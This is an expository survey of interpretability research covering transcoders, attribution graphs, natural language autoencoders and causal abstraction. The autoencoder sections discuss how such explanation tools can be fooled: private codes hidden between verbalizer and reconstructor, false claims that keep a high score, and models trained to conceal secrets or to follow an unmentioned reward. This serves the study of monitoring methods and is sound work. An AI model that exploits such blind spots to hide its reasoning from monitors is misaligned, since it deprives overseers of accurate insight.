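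The mistake is easy to calculate in an idealised case where λ is 1, b is 2, and no other feature is active near p. At p, p·x is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the output is exactly p. If the first number drops to 0.5, p·x is 2.5 and the ReLU gives 0.5, which halves all three outputs.

| First three inputs | Correct output | Memorising feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
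| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The true function handles each number separately, while the transcoder combines the first three. Random test inputs would rarely reveal this, because the memorising feature is active only when those three numbers add up to more than 2. If each number is nonzero a tenth of the time, that happens about once in 48,000 inputs.

An error term would correct the replacement's output at the original input without correcting its mechanism. At (0.5, 1, 1), the error term is (0, 0.5, 0.5), and adding it gives the correct output. If the second number drops to 0.8 while the error term stays fixed, as in a local replacement model, the replacement gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.8) instead of the correct (0.5, 0.8, 1).

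Olah offers all this as an informal note, to be read with low confidence. A memorising feature would be correct if the original network had also memorised p, as language models surely do with some texts. Reconstruction error at p is zero whether or not the original network memorised it, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

### Comparing responses to small changes

At p, the two methods respond differently to a small change in the input. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, in which each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. For the first three numbers at p, the true Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature's Jacobian has ones in all nine entries.

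Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the difference between the two tables to the training objective:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

Calculating the full tables for a large model would take a very large amount of compute. Multiplying both tables by the same random vector and comparing the results takes little compute, and on average it gives the same penalty up to a constant. In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features used at p stayed slightly rotated.

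Transcoders can get round the penalty by using a feature with large weights and a very negative constant. Such a feature responds steeply to small changes while being barely active, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to a simple count of active features helped significantly. More fundamentally, a perfect match may be undesirable. If a network spreads a feature over ten neurons that also have other functions, Olah expects the network's Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones for the other functions. The explanation should leave out those nine, so it is unclear how close a match to aim for.

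The comparison also covers only the inputs tested. Two functions can have the same outputs and Jacobians on all the training data and still differ on inputs containing a trigger absent from that data.

### Measurements in language models

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the MLP's Jacobian with the transcoder's in Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3.

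Nearly all of that came from features that each copied a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski label a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output vectors closely align with those of one neuron in the original MLP. On their own, the neuron features reached the full transcoder's 0.3, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. This weakens the case for transcoders, which researchers introduced on the grounds that single neurons were too hard to interpret.

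A score as low as 0.3 can mean that the transcoder has left a lot out, which is less serious than getting the mechanism wrong. As Lindsey, Chen and colleagues point out in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a transcoder's Jacobian can't have a higher rank than the number of active features, so it can respond to only that many independent directions at once. Suppose an MLP responded equally strongly to 1,000 directions, and a transcoder with 64 active features matched 64 of them perfectly. The cosine similarity would be √(64/1000), or about 0.25. This explanation is weaker for the features that don't copy neurons, since Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared features one at a time and found these less aligned with the MLP.

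Retraining gave a similar result. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a dictionary of a million features from a different random start, only about 22,000 of the features reappeared. About half of these were neuron features. The original layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP and training a linear correction for the result, instead of using a transcoder. This reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than a transcoder did, but it kept the model's final predictions closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. Some of what transcoders learn apparently improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. Transcoders did have features for specific two-word phrases that single neurons almost never picked out, though Shabalin and Piotrowski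 are unsure whether the original model represents those phrases separately.

Making transcoders bigger may not help. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found on the 18-layer model that agreement between the Jacobians seemed to worsen as transcoders grew. They had more success with a different kind of replacement, which combines a few linear transformations chosen for each input and so isn't limited to one direction per active component. These results are preliminary.

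In all of these experiments, the correct explanation was unknown. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a small language model on children's stories and allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in its MLP to be active at once. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure that SAEs and transcoders are supposed to find. They trained an SAE and a transcoder, each with 8,192 features and the same limit of eight active at once.

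The average cosine similarity between a true output vector and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, and the ranking held across several variants and random seeds. This is evidence that predicting a computation constrains an explanation more than copying a state does. But although the transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01, a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The average could also come from a mixture of near-perfect matches and complete misses. An explanation can therefore account for 99% of an MLP's output without closely matching the vectors that produced it.

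### Matching every layer

Olah responds to the worry that replacements diverge from the original by pointing out that each transcoder has to predict the network's true state after a single nonlinear step. Matching every layer leaves much less room for a different mechanism than matching only the final output. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every operation would probably be the same program.

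That seems right for ordinary transcoders, though the memorising feature shows that even within one layer, a transcoder can match outputs by a different mechanism. Cross-layer transcoders have more room to do this. They too must match the output of every MLP, but an early feature can write directly to a late layer, so they needn't follow the model's intermediate steps.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this in a network that computes a logical formula from four inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer uses those results to check whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had one first-layer feature for each of the four input combinations that make the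 formula true, and these features wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output.

The transcoder had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table. Every layer's output was correct, so Olah's condition held, but the explanation wrongly implied that the second step did not depend on the first. An intervention that blocks the first layer's results from reaching the second exposes the error, because the real network can then no longer compute the formula, while the lookup table still works.

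The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because letting an already active early feature write to another layer usually adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature in that layer. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk in the Copenhagen example. Their cross-layer graph did not show a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and if the original model contains that chain, the graph is unfaithful to the model.

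### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by switching off features one at a time in the real model and recording the effects on later features. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Agreement declined over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged badly.

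The best-known individual test is the Dallas example from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku might have reached "Austin" in two steps, through Texas, or by a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The attribution graph contained both routes. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis about Haiku.

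Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. These results fit the graph, and the researchers had chosen and labeled the groups before seeing the results.

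The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Suppressing the Texas features and activating these California features on the original Dallas prompt produced "Sacramento".

This is much better evidence than a matching output from the replacement model, because the answer came from Haiku. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a replacement model that misdescribes the original will tend to predict effects that don't appear, although the features being tested still come from the replacement model.

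The swap doesn't establish how much the Texas step contributes to the ordinary answer. Lindsey and colleagues pushed the Texas features to negative values, well beyond switching them off, and Ameisen and colleagues explain that injected features often have to be much stronger than normal in such experiments. A strong enough intervention could make the two-step route determine the answer even if the memorised link usually contributed more. Measuring the Texas step's normal contribution would require disabling each route separately, with features at ordinary strengths.

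The experiment also doesn't confirm every arrow in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues note that the direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly guaranteed to agree with the graph, because they calculate the arrow from the same fixed connections that carry the effect. The informative results are the effects further along, especially on the model's final answer. But that answer depends on whole groups of features changing at once, so it can't show that each feature has the right label, or that the California features represented only California and didn't also directly promote "Sacramento".

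The Dallas experiment also covers only one sentence, which comes from a selected set. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The experiment supports a two-step route in Haiku for one geography question. It provides much less evidence about a prompt like the scrambled malware request, where the graph consists mostly of error terms and there are few features to swap.

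## Text explanations scored by rebuilding the activation

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders return directions and numbers, which a person or another model still has to put into words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation directly in English, without a dictionary of features. Researchers still score the description by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it, and readers will tend to assume that a fluent description with a high score is true.

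### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into four or five short passages of text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains the activation where a word would normally be.

The other copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. It contains only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. A learned linear formula converts its state at the last token of the text into a copy ĥ of the original activation h. Training minimizes the average ‖h − ĥ‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 beforehand, so only its direction matters.

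Training can't start from unmodified copies, because a language model hasn't been trained to read an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be thinking about at each cut. Then they trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4. The summaries are guesses, since Claude was given the texts but not the activations.

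Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖². Training makes the higher-reward explanations more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning to rebuild activations from the new explanations. FVE rises to 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

The reward doesn't require readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer began writing garbled text even as FVE rose. Besides using the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues penalize the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current word probabilities and those it would have assigned just after the warm start. This keeps its writing close to the style of the summaries.

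### What the developers checked

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could develop a hidden code, in which phrases stand for something other than their ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but those changes also removed information.

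The explanations did less well on accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split them into separate claims and check each claim against the text the target model had been reading. In one false claim, about a passage on Korean royal history, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, but only 28% of claims about a particular entity and 24% of claims about a detail were. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

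Results are worse for open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three of them and found that false and unsupported content increased as FVE rose. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. More than 75% of the claims in each one's explanations were either contradicted or unsupported by the source text.

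Yet the same explanations were informative: a language model that saw only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples shows how an explanation can be informative and still get details wrong. The source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is revealing someone's real name, but the names it gives are "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

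Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the reconstructor distinguished true claims from false ones by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting a true claim increased the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim that was related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy, so the increase from a single deletion is only weak evidence about that claim. They remark that if true claims help more, training would be expected to favour them, which doesn't fit the flat rate of false claims.

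### Identifying a state and characterising it

The objection from Šekrst and Geld, that a text can pick out an activation and still misdescribe it, rests on three premises:

1. To rebuild an activation, a text only has to identify which activation it is.
2. One clause can do this while another clause characterises the activation, by describing what it does in the model.
3. The score rewards the characterising clause only for where it moves the rebuilt vector, and a false clause can move the vector to the same place.

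One example is an explanation that an activation fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, someone could delete the part about softening bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score might barely change. Changing the activation and watching the output would distinguish these explanations, as the Dallas experiment did for "Texas".

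The reward depends only on the distance between h and ĥ, which almost directly implies that an explanation need only identify h to score well. An experiment by Zhang and Turner supports this. They warm-started an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal warm start. A judge model rated 0.7% of its claims as true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

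Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even in the false summaries. That word may have provided most of the information needed for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA using only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, it still reached 0.67. So an explanation can get nearly its full score from a small true part, even if the rest is false.

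The distinction between the two kinds of clause is less secure. Some clauses do both jobs, such as "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'", which names a word that the activation may well encode and also gives that word a role. Training also tends to remove clauses that contribute nothing, because the length of an explanation is limited and a useless sentence takes up room that a useful one could fill. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary, and reinforcement learning eliminated it within the first 12% of the run. A characterising clause that survives training therefore probably affects the reconstruction, at least somewhat.

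The last premise is therefore the important one, because it concerns clauses that do move the vector. A thought experiment supports it. Suppose an engineer rewired the layers after the one the NLA reads, so that the "sorry" activation made the model blunter instead of gentler. For any given input, the activation at the NLA's layer would be the same as before, and so would every explanation's score. But "the model is deciding to soften bad news" would no longer be true. Like the training objective of a standard SAE, the score doesn't depend on what the network later does with the activation.

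The verbalizer's explanations could still be right about what activations do. The verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think models have some ability to describe their own activations. But the reason to believe the explanations would then be the verbalizer's record on independently checked claims, not its FVE.

The claim-deletion data seem to count against Šekrst and Geld, since true claims mattered more to the reconstruction. They reply that the score tracks closeness and that true claims are the closest on average. They argue that a score measuring truth would penalise related and unrelated false claims equally. This argument is slightly too strong, because a related false claim is often partly true. An explanation that names the wrong Korean chronicle still correctly places the text in Korean history, and a graded measure of truth would give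 it some credit. The data are therefore compatible with the score measuring either closeness or degree of truth. They also cover only claims about the input text, so they can't show how claims about what an activation does affect the reconstruction.

### Changing one word

A better test of the last premise keeps the wording nearly constant and changes only whether a claim is true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. One explanation described a user asking about trademark compliance, and the other changed only "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each version, and the version whose rebuilt activation was closer to the real one counted as the better explanation.

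The original explanation scored better than an explanation of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than a version with one altered claim in only 60.2% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, is 47% to 73%, so the score may favor true claims slightly or not at all.

The geometry explains why the difference is so small. The reconstruction typically misses the real activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras (which is accurate enough for angles this small), the new error is

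√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

or 0.06 degrees more than before. Denamganaï measured an average increase of 0.06 degrees for the false rivals. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. The reconstructor is thus more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a false claim.

However, Denamganaï's 60.2% figure assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. This is doubtful, because Lek and colleagues found no support in the source text for 93% of the claims made by Anthropic's released NLA for the same model. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer either. The angles are better evidence because they show that changing one word hardly affects the score, whichever version is true.

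### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, applied a similar test claim by claim, also to a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit uses a normalised reconstruction score,

r = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and the real activation, and c₀ is the average similarity when the two don't belong together. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test a claim, Dingeto changes it to a false alternative, rebuilds the activation and measures how far r falls. A claim is grounded if r falls by more than a set threshold.

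Grounding in this sense is a relation between a claim and the reconstruction, so a grounded claim may be false or may describe something the model does not use.

The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims in them were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). The score depended on the general subject rather than on these specific claims. Paraphrased explanations kept 89% of the score, while explanations with the content words masked kept 4%.

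The 2% is a lower bound, because the method misses some claims that reflect the activation. In a control where the activation was known to encode a particular topic, that topic was identified from the reconstruction score only 28% of the time. Judging from Denamganaï's angles, a one-word change may move the reconstruction too little to cross any reasonable threshold. An explanation may also give the same information twice, so changing one mention leaves the other in place.

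The test's flaws are probably not the only reason the figure is low, though. Dingeto also trained simple probes on the activations, and they recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. Many of the details in the explanations are probably not in the activation in a form these methods can read. The verbalizer has to write something, so it adds details that suit the subject.

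### Private codes

A claim can also be grounded and false. Dingeto studied this with small models trained on artificial stories, in which the correct answer to every question is known. Each story has a name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The NLA reads the activation between the object and the activity, so the activation can't contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA produced a story in which Mia is at a market with a mirror, and later paints and finds a shell. This explanation scored 0.94.

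| Word in the explanation | Correct word | Fall in score when the word is changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the only true one. It depends most on "paint", although the activity had not yet happened when the NLA read the activation. Training had evidently produced a convention between the verbalizer and the reconstructor in which these words carried other information about the activation. Dingeto calls such conventions private codes and found them in all five runs with standard training.

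To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. In the parts of the story where codes had formed, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had been grounded mostly stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in much larger NLAs. Denamganaï also found little sign of them after having an outside model reword the explanations. The rewording typically did only 2% as much damage as substituting an explanation of another conversation. The warm start in ordinary English and the KL penalty may well prevent codes at that scale. Dingeto's models may also be unusually prone to codes because their vocabularies are tiny and their sentence patterns are fixed.

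But paraphrasing would probably miss a code like the one in the table. A good paraphrase of "at the market carrying a mirror" still places Mia at a market with a mirror, and so does a French translation. These tests can rule out codes that depend on exact wording, but not a convention in which one meaning stands for another. Zhang and Turner suggest something similar as one possible reason their mostly false explanations scored so well. Swapping in an independently trained reconstructor is the better check.

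### Changing what gets trained

Dingeto tried to fix the problem by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The verbalizer learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, but an independent audit found no more grounded claims than before.

Changing the target model's training worked better. During that training, Dingeto's method adds small linear predictors that must recover chosen facts from an activation. This pushes the model to keep those facts easy to read. New NLAs trained on the artificial-story models reported the chosen facts almost perfectly, and no private codes appeared in five runs. The model's ordinary loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

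The gain was smaller in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, where 44% of the words the verbalizer reported were in the text, up from 6%. Probes recovered the chosen facts much more reliably than the verbalizer did, so an auditor would do better to check the text with probes. An adversary who edits an explanation to maximise its reconstruction score can include a false claim with almost no loss in that score, but probes on the specially trained model still detect most such claims.

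The remedy has limits that matter for safety. It covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and most of the benefit disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors. Dingeto also notes that the remedy shows what an activation stores, not what the model uses. In one check, altering the stored content barely changed the model's behaviour.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. They point out that squared error can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The text "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the best guess under squared error is still zero, as it was without the text. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise,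 as "horizontal" does.

With this reward, 61–73% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78–84% in Lek and colleagues' own standard runs, and the explanations remained about as informative. The new reward also depends only on the activation, so the thought experiment about rewired layers applies to it too.

### Hypotheses, and a way to test them

Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. But Anthropic also advises readers to look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and to confirm findings by other methods. If an NLA is treated as a source of hypotheses in this way, most of the criticism above is no longer persuasive, because a source of hypotheses can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time.

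In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had misidentified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data, searched for it, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. These examples confirmed the hypothesis without any use of the reconstruction score.

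Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLA descriptions against known answers. They used model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or secret. Each of these models was trained to conceal a word. They used an NLA to describe the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. For most of the models, the description revealed the secret word.

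Šekrst and Geld accept that NLAs can supply hypotheses but object that confirmation is missing for the most important ones. Researchers can check a claim about language switching against training data, but a production model comes with no such record of a hidden objective or an unspoken belief that a situation is a test.

Editing the explanation offers a partial answer, because it needs only the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break referred repeatedly to a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from both versions. The difference between the two,

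Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

is a direction that should represent the edit. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen length:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions were incoherent.

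A success shows that the reconstructor can turn an edit to the text into a change that has the expected effect on the real model, but not that the original text was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that adding a "mouse" direction might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit". Running the same edit on a prompt where the model has no rhyme to plan would help show whether the effect depends on such a plan.

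Their other experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's text so that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting direction at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random direction. The edit didn't name any number, so it can't have worked by promoting a particular answer.

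They conclude that the explanation captured a belief about the reward that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld think it is safer to conclude only that the altered state affects the choice, because that state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and the edit would have the same effect in each case. Their weaker conclusion seems right. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

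Negative results are also hard to interpret, because they may mean only that the NLA was trained at the wrong layer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited text, instead of adding a direction, it did not change how Opus 4.6 continued. The same replacement consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 write "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

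Šekrst and Geld propose using these edits as a routine check on characterising clauses. An auditor would edit the clause and rebuild the activation. If the reconstruction didn't change, the auditor would mark the clause as unverified. Otherwise, the auditor would steer with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and see whether the model behaved as the clause predicts. The procedure is sensible but needs a minimum size for that difference. A one-token edit in Denamganaï's experiment moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, which is a distance of about 0.03 for a vector of length 1. Steering with α at 0.5 would magnify that difference about 18 times, along with any error from the reconstructor.

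Much of this difficulty arises because the steering direction comes from the reconstructor. A researcher could instead run the model on a couplet that calls for "mouse", record its activation at the line break, and insert that activation into the "rabbit" run. The model itself would then have produced the inserted activation.

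## Interchange interventions and exact causal abstraction

Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input but set part of its state to the value it takes on a source input. Here the "rabbit" couplet is the base and the "mouse" couplet is the source. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives two other names for the technique, activation patching and resampling ablation, and notes that the inserted values are always ones the network reaches on actual inputs. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose the direction or size of the change.

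One swap tests one claim about one state. The theory of causal abstraction uses many swaps to test a whole algorithm.

### Two ways to add three numbers

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are neurons and whose learned parameters determine the rules. A short algorithm is also a causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses "algorithm" for any hypothesis about how to solve a task, written as a causal model with input, intermediate and output variables.

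Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and never makes a mistake. It might follow either of these algorithms:

P: s = a + b, then answer = s + c

Q: t = b + c, then answer = a + t

Both always give the right sum and differ only in their intermediate variables, s and t, so the network's ordinary answers can't show which one it follows.

To test whether the network follows P, we need to specify where in the network to find s. An alignment map does this by assigning each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network's state. It also specifies which value of the variable each state of that part represents. Suppose a researcher proposes that a group of neurons, L, holds s.

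*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes how to fill in the rest of the map. On every input, the state of L must stand for the value that P gives s. For example, on (4, 5, 9) it must stand for 9. Sometimes no consistent map exists. If L were in the same state for (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9), that state would have to stand for both 3 and 9, and the claim that L holds s would fail before any swap.

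### Swapping the intermediate value

To test P, the researcher runs the network on the source (4, 5, 9) and records the state of L, then runs it on the base (1, 2, 3), replaces the state of L with the recorded one, and runs the later layers. If L holds a + b, the network should add 9 from the source to c = 3 from the base and output 12. If L holds b + c, it should add 14 from the source to a = 1 from the base and output 15. An output of 15 refutes P as an account of L, and an output of 12 refutes Q.

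The numbers matter. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduced this adding network with the source (4, 5, 6). With that source, P gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and Q gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, so the swap could not have separated them. (They were illustrating the method for P alone.)

The source (4, 5, 9) has a blind spot as well. If L held only c, the swap would give 1 + 2 + 9, which is also 12. A source of (2, 4, 7) gives a different answer for every possibility:

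| What L holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 9) | Answer with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 12 | 10 |
| a and b | 12 | 9 |
| a and c | 15 | 11 |
| b and c | 15 | 12 |
| all three | 18 | 13 |

Even a well-chosen pair tests the network only on that pair. The network might follow P for small numbers and do something else for large ones. If each of the three numbers ranges from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million pairs of base and source. For a small network, a computer can check them all. A single wrong answer refutes the claim that the network follows P exactly, with s at L.

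### A diagram with two routes

The general requirement is that two routes lead to the same place. This table shows them for the swap above, assuming that P is correct:

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm P | s = 3, answer 6 | s = 9, answer 12 |
| Network | L in its state for (1, 2, 3) | L in its state for (4, 5, 9), output stands for 12 |

Moving right in the table means intervening, and moving up means translating from the network to the algorithm. Someone who starts at the bottom left can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then intervene on P. If both routes always end at the same values in the top right, mathematicians say that the diagram commutes. As an equation,

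τ(N(x; i)) = A(τ(x); ω(i))

where N(x; i) is the state that the network reaches on input x under the intervention i, and A is the same for the algorithm. The function τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. Here ω turns "put L in its state for (4, 5, 9)" into "set s to 9". The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if the equation holds for every intervention in the chosen set.

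This definition comes from research on causation in general. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) studied when a coarse causal model and a detailed one can both be right about the same system. Their example of a failure is a model that treats total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Researchers once used such models, but some trials found that raising total cholesterol increased the risk and others found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which is harmful, and HDL cholesterol, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect. No choice of τ and ω can therefore make the diagram commute for a model that contains only the total.

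Rubenstein and colleagues called two models an exact transformation if the pair passed their test. They also required that every intervention on the coarse model correspond to at least one on the detailed model, so that the coarse model can't contain variables that nobody could set in practice.

### Separate groups of neurons

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that this test was far too easy to pass, partly because Rubenstein and colleagues let the researcher choose τ and ω separately. A convenient choice of ω can then hide real differences between the interventions possible at the two levels. Beckers and Halpern proposed a series of stricter definitions in which the translation of states determines the translation of interventions.

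They use an election to show why it matters which interventions are allowed. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The members of a group all respond to the advertisements in the same way, so a simpler model can replace the individual votes with three group totals. This works as long as the only possible interventions are on the advertisements. If someone could also change voter 3's vote, it would be unclear which intervention on the simpler model should correspond to that change.

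Their strictest definition is constructive abstraction, which they expect to be the most useful in practice. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups and computes each high-level variable from its own group. In the adding network, s would get one group of neurons and c another. Neurons that don't correspond to anything in the algorithm can go in a leftover group.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives a small example of an abstraction that is exact but not constructive. Two variables, X₁ and X₂, are each 0 or 1. The same system can be described with Y₁, which is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and Y₂, which equals X₂. The new description loses no information, but reading X₁ now requires both Y₁ and Y₂. Setting X₁ to 0 means copying the current value of Y₂ into Y₁ rather than fixing a variable at a constant.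 The diagram still commutes if copying counts as an intervention, but no single variable in the new description corresponds to X₁.

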